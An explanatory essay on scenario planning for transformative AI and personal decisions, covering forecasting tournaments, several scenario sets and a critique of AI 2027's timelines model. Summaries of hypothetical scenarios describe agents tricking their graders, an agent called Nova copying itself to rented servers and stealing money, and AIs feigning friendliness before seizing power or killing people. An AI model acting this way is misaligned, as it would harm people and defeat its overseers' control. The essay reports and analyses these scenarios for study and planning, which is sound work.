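# Scenario planning for transformative AI and its effect on individual life decisions

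## What scenario planning is and why effective altruists apply it to AI

Scenario planning is a way to make decisions when the future is hard to predict. The planner describes several courses events might take and asks how a given plan would fare in each. Armies, companies and governments have used it since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have adopted it to describe how very capable AI might arrive and what would follow. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Some of these researchers and their readers have left university, switched careers, stopped saving for retirement or put off having children because of what they expect from AI. Whether such a choice follows from a scenario depends a good deal on what a scenario is and why someone wrote it.

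Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because AGI is defined by what a machine can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, years could separate the two. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. American factories needed two to four decades to turn electricity into large productivity gains, though software spreads much faster than dynamos did. A person's timelines are their beliefs about when a stated level of AI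 will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects it soon.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, in a way that can later be scored. In the spring of 2026, for example, a panel of AI experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR, the organisation that runs the test, publishes the results, so anyone can check the prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8.

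A scenario describes one possible course of events and need not include a probability. For example, a scenario about AI might be that by 2029 AI agents write nearly all commercial software, firms stop hiring junior programmers, and universities cut their computer science courses by half. No test result will settle whether that was a good scenario, but a programming student can still use it by asking whether her degree and savings would get her through such a year.

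Even professionals confuse scenarios with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute described to its panel a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then asked what share of the panel would, when the time came, choose that scenario as the closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the scenario's probability. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because a panellist can choose the closest of several scenarios without believing that all of it came true.

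### From nuclear war to oil

The magazine strategy+business dates the origins of scenario planning to the late 1940s. The method's best-known pioneer was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US military. Kahn used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, which nobody could extrapolate from experience.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the French arm of the oil company Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. Shell had been planning six years ahead on the assumption that past trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that forecasts are often reasonably accurate because most years resemble the year before, which is why companies come to rely on them. But they fail when a company needs them most, when a large shift makes its whole strategy obsolete. He proposed that companies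 stop looking for better forecasters and make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

In an early attempt in France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four scenarios, but these gave managers nothing to act on. The planners made progress when they began to separate what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. They went through the oil exporters one by one and saw that no country had both ample reserves and an ample ability to spend the income, so none had good reason to pump as much as the demand forecasts required. A supply shock was almost certain, but its date was not known. The planners' scenarios of September 1972 placed it in 1975, about two years later than it actually came, in the autumn of 1973.

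Shell's planners also wrote scenarios for managers who believed the old growth would continue. One, the "three-miracles" scenario, showed that the managers would be right only if there were huge finds in every oil region at once, producers were willing to exhaust their only resource, and no wars or accidents occurred. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil shock arrived 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Anyone who rearranges their life around an early date for AGI also has to consider how much they would regret it if AGI arrived later.

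A 2013 Harvard Business Review article looking back on Wack and his colleague Edward Newland concluded that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future". After the 1972 presentations, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. From then on, the team aimed to change how managers saw the world. This is Wack's account of his own work, so it is weak evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions in general, but good evidence of what the inventors of the corporate version wanted from them.

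### How AI became a personal question

Effective altruism grew up in the years around 2010, with a strong base among philosophers at Oxford. Its members compare causes by how much good a given sum of money or a working life can do in each. One of its best-known organisations, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a career. Many effective altruists also read LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its regulars, who often call themselves rationalists, like to assign probabilities to their beliefs, and they think less of a belief that doesn't affect what its holder does. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence before he founded the forum, so the subject was discussed there from the start.

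Effective altruists who pick a career for its effect on the world have to consider when AGI might arrive, because eight years of training could end too late to matter, or a machine could be doing the job by then. Once they take the date seriously for work, they will find it hard to ignore in their personal lives, since a pension pays out after decades and a child born now will look for a first job in the 2040s.

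### Why some researchers turned to scenarios

Scenarios are needed because the date when transformative AI will arrive is uncertain. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects), argues that the date can't be known, because neither expertise in AI nor skill in forecasting has produced reliable predictions. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the first of those dates was 2060. Skilled forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar cases, but they have no earlier cases of a civilisation building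 transformative AI.

Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity* sets out a research programme for testing strategies against many possible futures. Its researchers vary "strategic parameters", which are uncertain features of the future such as the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of making AI safe, and examine how they combine. Looking at parameters together can reverse a judgement. Most people who fear AI would prefer it to arrive late, but if safety turned out to be easy, an early arrival might be better. Forecasts are still needed to judge which scenarios are more likely, because few plans work in all of them.

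Two forecasting exercises did much to support the case. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. On its scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range of answers gets zero, and one who puts more of it near the truth gets a higher score. The pooled forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

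A Metaculus employee disputed Prieto's verdict of "narrowly beats chance" in the comments on the forum copy of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site and makes the comparison harsh. An earlier, smaller series, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, scored 1.766. The forecasters therefore showed some skill on hard questions.

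The other, more ambitious exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. Over four stages, participants forecast alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The institute paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because it could not wait until 2100 to check the long-range forecasts, it scored those questions partly by how well participants predicted the others' answers.

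On AI the two groups ended far apart. Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, gives the medians:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with money on offer for persuading the other side, but neither group changed its views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people look for evidence that suits them when they face no prospect of an embarrassing correction. The make-up of the groups may also have played a part. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of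 the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report, where about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to an effective altruism meetup. The expert figure therefore comes partly from the effective altruism movement, whose worries it seems to confirm.

Disagreement about when AI will arrive explains only some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The experts then put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. Yet when asked how to allocate an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI. People can therefore disagree widely about a probability and still agree on what to do, just as they can share a forecast and choose different actions. Hadshar adds that for individuals, personal fit may outweigh the forecasts.

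### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On AI, both groups had been too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of progress the averages were 24.6% and 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

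The data give little reason to think that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy on the short-range questions was also not associated with any particular view of the long-range risks.

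Forecasts made later have done better over short spans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close on tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* rates the pooled forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Forecasters have disagreed widely about the more distant future. Sarma and colleagues report on a panel of experts who were asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the panel gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

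Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are no more settled. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2033, using a fairly undemanding definition of AGI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in what year most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050. A 30-year-old with a pension would have reason to plan differently for AGI in 2033 than for AGI in 2050.

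### To test, to predict, to persuade

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to build scenarios, just as defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Shell originally used scenarios this way, to test plans. A scenario used for this purpose has to be plausible and has to describe a future in which the plan might fail, but it can be quite unlikely.

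Other writers use scenarios to make predictions. *AI 2027*, the best-known example, tells a dated story in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and presents it as a best guess. Like any forecast, such a scenario should be checked against what actually happens, and each added detail makes it less likely to be entirely correct.

Scenarios can also be used to persuade, as Wack used his after he gave up on merely informing people. A scenario used this way succeeds if it changes minds, and a vivid one may do so whether or not it is likely to come true. One text can serve all these purposes, and readers do not always notice which one has influenced them. Someone who keeps a year's pay in the bank in case an AI scenario comes true only needs to find it plausible, but emptying a pension because of it requires knowing how probable it is, and the scenario may not give a probability.

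## Sets of possible AI futures, from stagnation to runaway progress

A single scenario doesn't show what else might happen. Planners who want to test a decision against several futures usually choose strategic parameters, give each a few possible values, and treat every combination of values as a scenario.

Convergence Analysis gives an example that combines two parameters, each with three values, into nine scenarios. The first parameter is the time until AGI, with values borrowed from the economist Anton Korinek. The second is the difficulty of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its values are the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases that the AI company Anthropic had described.

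| Alignment | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Pessimistic | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The planner then checks how a plan would work in each scenario in the grid. Anthropic did something like this for its research on making AI safer and measuring how safe it is. In the optimistic case, the research helps to build useful systems and show that they are safe. In the intermediate case, it may prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, the attempts to make AI safe fail, but the measurements let Anthropic convince others that the problem can't be solved. The research is worth doing in all three cases, though Anthropic also sells AI and so has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

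### From nine scenarios to fifteen million

The number of scenarios is found by multiplying together the number of values each parameter can take, so it grows quickly as parameters are added. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through at most four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield used five to examine whether European competition law could still restrain AI companies in different futures. Four of them (the key inputs to AI, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of developers) took three values each, and the fifth, the nature of the developers and their relationship, took six, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 scenarios. A shorter version published on Verfassungsblog, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), has a sixth parameter, the technical architecture of the systems.

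Hua and Belfield assessed the parameters of their AI scenarios one at a time, which took 18 judgements instead of the 486 needed to cover every combination. They found that competition law would stay strong in some cases and weaken badly in others. This method could miss effects that appear only when parameters combine.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes possible futures using 14 parameters, including the speed of progress, the leading region, the strength of international governance and the main type of risk. Four parameters have four values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations, too many for a person to review one by one. (The text mentions 47 values, but the table lists 46, and 46 produces this total.)

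### Cutting the number down

General morphological analysis reduces so many combinations to a few that make sense. A combination is impossible if any two of its values contradict each other, so the analyst can compare values two at a time instead of examining whole combinations. Suppose she decides that an arms race can't coexist with strong international governance. Kilian and colleagues have four values for the state of the race and three for governance, so ruling out that pair removes a twelfth of all the combinations, or about 1.26 million. After ruling out enough pairs, she can group the remaining combinations and write a story for each group.

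Kilian and colleagues adapted the method by adding a survey. They asked specialists, including staff at AI companies and people they reached through AI safety forums, to rate each value for likelihood and for its impact on security and stability. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found too speculative to judge. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs of values, they had 1,120 left. They gave each pair the average of its two members' scores and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user of such an algorithm chooses how many groups it should form. Kilian and colleagues settled on four:

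- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062. Cyberattacks are the main danger.
- *Accelerating Change*: advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062. Technology giants gain power at the expense of states, and society changes faster than its institutions can manage.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: in the same period, many modest AI systems become capable together by communicating with one another, and people may lose control of the network.
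- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a sudden jump in ability before 2042, outside the West. The survey answers made this the least likely future and the most dangerous.

The averaging is hard to defend if the scores are read as probabilities. AGI scored 0.51 for likelihood and a "competitive takeoff", in which states and companies race towards advanced AI, scored 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. But two events together can't be more likely than the less likely one alone, so the probability of the pair is at most 0.51 and could be far lower. The likelihoods for the three arrival periods also add up to 151%, because respondents rated each value separately. The scores are therefore a measure of what worried respondents rather than the odds of any of the four futures.

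### Diagrams of cause and effect

Other researchers diagram the complexity instead of reducing it. Clarke and colleagues, in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI. According to Convergence Analysis, the map has 26 parameters, each with its own submodel, and arrows showing which parameters influence others. All paths eventually lead to the probability of an existential catastrophe. The software version accepts probability estimates, so users who disagree with one can change it and see how much the result changes.

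A causal diagram makes it easy to test a policy. For example, the user could represent a law that slowed the race between companies by changing one parameter, then follow its effects through the diagram. With morphological analysis, the planner has to work out what the law would do in each finished scenario. But the diagram has to be right from the start, and one missing arrow can make the answer wrong. Convergence Analysis doubts that a causal diagram can capture a process this complex and unprecedented, and notes that safety engineers have moved away from such diagrams in their own field.

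A related technique, scenario network mapping, uses whole scenarios as nodes and links them with causal arrows. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) recommends it because it can hold 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional methods. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) instead looks for the points where futures diverge. It lists six constraints on machines, such as limits on their autonomy, energy efficiency or ability to improve themselves. Depending on which constraints hold, the result is a single dominant superintelligence, several rivals, an "ecosystem" of interdependent machines that nobody can stop, or machines that never reach human ability.

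### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote their scenarios for policymakers, but these come closer than the academic sets to describing ordinary life. The team works at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question:

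- Can AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned once people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the best American developer less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one?
- Is any developer at least a year ahead of all its rivals?
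- Can anyone download a very powerful model?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win the race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team considered two or three questions at a time and discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it decided that governments would not start an arms race unless AI could speed up AI research, which alone removed a quarter of the 512. It grouped the rest into ten draft stories, then revised them for months with comments from 20 outside experts. In the early drafts the arms race led to open conflict. Reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final version includes both. The team relied on judgement at least as much as calculation to produce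 the published set, which has five scenarios with two endings each.

In *Plateau*, AI companies run out of good training data. Agents learn to trick the software that grades them and lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. By late 2026, investors have stopped paying for ever larger models. In the happier ending, AI shares crash, but cheap assistants spread, and most people have time to adapt. Writers and doctors work with AI and keep their jobs. In the other ending, a late breakthrough produces a model that anyone can download. Hackers strip out its safeguards, and small firms and town governments suffer waves of extortion.

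In *Big AI*, agents are capable but still need supervision, and by the end of 2027 they work like interns who can handle projects of several hours. Economic growth rises modestly. In the darker ending, US growth rises by about one percentage point, unemployment edges up, and fewer students choose computer science. People still control the AI, but five American companies have become so powerful that some can threaten to leave Europe if it regulates them.

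The turning point of *Diplomacy* comes in late 2027, when an AI agent called Nova, told by a user to make quick profits, copies itself to rented servers and steals or swindles about $140,000 before anyone stops it. Frightened governments start to cooperate. In the better ending, they license a few companies, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and by 2032 the world economy is growing by 7% a year. Unemployment rises where labour protection is weak, and governments give up on retraining workers and redistribute wealth instead. In the other ending, alignment research falls behind, and the US and China keep their best systems secret under a truce that neither trusts.

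In *Arms race*, the same two countries run secret national projects, and junior programming jobs disappear as AI takes over software development. One ending is a war over Taiwan in which machines order retaliation within seconds. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads to limits on commercial AI, and markets crash. Many workers in this future stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families.

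In *Take-off*, the most extreme scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research by the summer of 2028. Unemployment jumps in many countries the next year, and by 2030 AI runs entire organisations while people approve its recommendations. If the systems are friendly, the economy grows by more than 10% a year, most countries pay a basic income, and the remaining jobs are mostly care, art, mentoring and varied physical work. If the systems were only pretending to be friendly, they kill dozens of leaders in 2032 and take over. Humans survive in comfortable reserves, but only 220 million are left by 2196.

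### Hopeful futures and a slow one

Convergence Analysis separates "threat models", which describe how an existential catastrophe could happen, from "theories of victory", which describe how it could be avoided. It found far less work on theories of victory, although it is easier for a planner to aim for a good outcome than to avoid every bad one. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, has tried to fill this gap by describing two hopeful pathways to 2035. In its "Tool AI" pathway, people choose to build powerful systems for specific tasks and hold back from building highly autonomous ones. In its "d/acc" pathway (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), AI is spread among many developers, and technologies that protect people take priority.

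A hopeful scenario also has to remain safe well after 2035. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. If it stays at 1%, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Convergence Analysis therefore wants theories of victory in which the yearly risk keeps falling.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it requires a special kind of future. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly firms reorganise, people learn and regulators gain confidence. They therefore expect even rapid progress in the laboratory to take decades to transform the economy, with more and more human work consisting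 of directing and supervising AI. They recommend that governments prioritise resilience to many kinds of trouble over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* takes the opposite view, that existing systems are enough to transform society and there is no business-as-usual future. *Take-off* also argues that a company could adopt an AI agent much faster than factories adopted electric motors, because an agent that uses the same software as an office worker needs no new machinery and little reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that somebody still has to trust the agent, take responsibility for its mistakes and rebuild the work around it.

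Most of these writers had governments in mind, so the household column below is an inference from their stories.

| Future | Speed | Outcome | For a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as Normal Technology | Decades | Gradual change under existing institutions | Ordinary careers and pensions still make sense |
| Plateau | Progress stalls in 2026 | Cheap, useful tools or a wave of cybercrime | Most jobs survive, AI shares don't |
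| Tool AI | Deliberate, to 2035 | Strong tools under human direction | Work changes, but people still do it |
| d/acc | Steady, to 2035 | Many developers and strong defences | More choice of tools, less dependence on a few firms |
| Big AI | Widespread agents by 2027 | Modest growth, five dominant firms | Office jobs at risk, shareholders gain |
| Diplomacy | Fast, then restrained | Licensed boom or uneasy truce | Some years of warning, then reliance on public support |
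| Arms race | Fast and secret | War or armed standoff | Fewer junior jobs, savings exposed to crashes |
| Take-off, friendly | Superintelligence by 2029 | Abundance | Unemployment, then a basic income |
| Take-off, hostile | Superintelligence by 2029 | AI seizes power | Private preparation is useless |

### What the method can miss

Scenarios built from expert opinion look more solid than the opinion itself. Convergence Analysis makes this point about Kilian and colleagues, whose four futures are only as accurate as the specialists they surveyed. It also applies to the Brussels scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre kept industry staff out of its expert group, but the group included two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The Centre also used that scenario's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. Any resemblance between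 its *Take-off* scenario and *AI 2027* is therefore not independent evidence for either.

The Centre also considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously on its own terms. That suits a ministry checking whether a law would work in each future, but a reader may count the endings as if each were equally likely. This would be especially misleading because the team left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It said it left them out because misuse matters more to policy, not because a harmless outcome is unlikely.

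A set of scenarios can vary only in the parameters its makers chose. The Centre's original list included job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment, but the team dropped it because they saw it as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. For a family, though, the main uncertainty is how far capable AI leads to lost jobs. That depends on labour law, hiring habits and taxes, none of which are among the nine questions. *Diplomacy* and *Take-off* mention that weak labour protection makes unemployment worse, but no two scenarios have the same technology and different levels of protection.

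*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that forecasters draw a technical path and then add generic social effects, when society's reactions can alter the path itself. Societies have often corrected themselves before a technology trapped them, and fear of AI already influences decisions about it. The paper recommends branching pathways in which social and technical changes affect each other, but acknowledges that it offers no full procedure for building them. *Diplomacy* partly answers the complaint, since public alarm about Nova changes what companies may release. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 papers for unstated assumptions about existential risk from AI, note that scholars still dispute whether AI could escape human control at all.

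Scenario planners accept much of this. The Centre describes its method as pragmatic and its scenarios as tools for stress-testing policies, not as predictions. Convergence Analysis says a set of scenarios can also help planners identify which questions are worth forecasting. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Planners should revisit any scenario in which AGI arrives late if AI systems become able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they do more than half of AI research. But policies for workers can wait until jobs and productivity visibly change.

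Sarma and colleagues also argue that preparing for the hard scenarios usually helps in the easy ones. For a household, that is true of an emergency fund but not of leaving a degree unfinished, which might make sense in *Take-off* but would be a serious mistake in *Plateau*.

### What 2026 made less plausible

*Plateau* was specific enough to be checked. It described progress levelling off and funding drying up by late 2026, but models kept improving throughout the year and companies spent more on data centres than before. It also described agents as unreliable, which fits poorly with METR's tests, where a model had managed three-hour software tasks by May. Progress could still stall in 2028 or later, but anyone who expects that now needs a reason other than the one in the scenario.

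Takahashi's permanent ceiling below human ability has also become hard to believe, since AI systems proved mathematical conjectures in 2026 that people had failed to prove for decades. The same results are evidence against a detail of *Big AI*, in which agents still can't come up with promising hypotheses in 2028. *Balancing Act*, which requires AI to remain weak for another generation, looks much less likely than it did to the specialists of 2022. "AI as Normal Technology" has held up better because its main claim is about how quickly people adopt AI, which a year of impressive laboratory results does little to test.

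The evidence is much less useful for choosing among the faster futures. The Centre gave several scenarios that began alike the same opening and had them diverge at a later event. *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* also share the same basic growth rate in computing power, 3.25-fold a year. The events that separate the two, an AI that escapes in late 2027 and a confrontation over Taiwan in 2028, still lie ahead. A family that followed the news closely through 2026 could have stopped planning for *Plateau* on its original dates without knowing whether to expect a treaty or a war.

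## AI 2027: a detailed scenario and its record

*AI 2027* tells a single story instead of comparing several. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong in it, but he foresaw AI systems that reason in steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting project. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more fun to read. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

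The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and working out each from the one before, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They extended existing trends and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames in which players act as companies and governments. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The first ending was grim, so the team wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They recommended neither ending and said their goal was accuracy.

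Working forward in this way tends to make a scenario too fast. Suppose it has ten steps, each of which will most likely take two months but occasionally takes a year. If the writer picks the most likely duration for every step, the scenario takes 20 months. But at least one step will probably take much longer than two months, so the real sequence will usually take more than 20.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

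The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. It builds the largest data centres in the world and trains a model with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. AI begins to automate coding in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects to catch up.

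In the scenario, AI takes over the rest of the coding at OpenBrain in 2027. Researchers can then test ideas as fast as their computers allow, and their progress is limited by how well they choose which experiments to run, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Once AI is better at that too, it can do the research by itself. Each generation of AI builds a more capable one sooner than people could, a process known as recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. This leads to superintelligence by the end of the year.

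The endings diverge when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using a system that its staff suspect of working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, and by the mid-2030s the AI has killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, the company makes its AI safe, but a small group of technology executives and American officials hold most of the power. Alexander called this outcome technofeudalism in *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

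### Why 2027

Few of the team expected everything in the scenario to happen by 2027. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the original date because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been a nuisance. Alexander and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

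The modal year comes before the median because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. She thinks it 70% likely that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

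The team added a note about this to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then many readers had taken the title as a prediction of the date. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely answer to the most important questions, but he agreed that many of the specific details were unlikely. Vivid detail can still make a story seem more probable.

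### The timelines model

The team supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the main estimates. The simpler of their two methods starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025.

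They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. In some runs of the model this doubling time stayed constant, which is exponential growth. In others, with a weight of about 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took 4.1 months and the third 3.6. This is one kind of "superexponential" growth. The total time for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

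The forecasters also chose different time horizons as the threshold for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work and Lifland ten years. Starting from 15 minutes, that is about 10 doublings for Jurkovic and 16 for Lifland. With exponential growth, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. With the superexponential curve, it would take 29 and 37 months, so a large disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only eight months.

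The model then shortened these times because better AI would speed up AI research. Lifland estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. The program drew random values for the uncertain quantities many times and counted how often each date came up. With Lifland's estimates, the median date was August 2027.

### titotal's critique

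In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which argued at length that this model's superexponential curve had little support. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed 45 months. At 45 months the horizon becomes infinite, and after that the formula gives meaningless answers.

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Even a model that could do only a nanosecond of work would reach any threshold within 45 months. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the team's program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035 because many runs didn't use the steep curve, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

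titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up one part of it, progress in algorithms, by 3% to 30%. A graph that the team had shared widely as a picture of their forecast didn't come from the model at all. In the second, more complicated method, which the team preferred, they had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the program used dates that the forecasters had chosen by hand. Lifland said the curve had informed their choice.

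METR had only 11 data points at the time, and very different curves could pass near them. titotal drew six and endorsed none:

| Assumption | A month and a half of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
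| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have proved too fast, since METR's best measurement in May 2026 was about three hours. That measurement is weaker evidence about the shape of the team's basic curve, because the data are too noisy to distinguish constant doubling times from shrinking ones. Before any allowance for faster research, growing from 15 minutes to three hours takes 16 months with constant doubling times and 14 months with shrinking ones.

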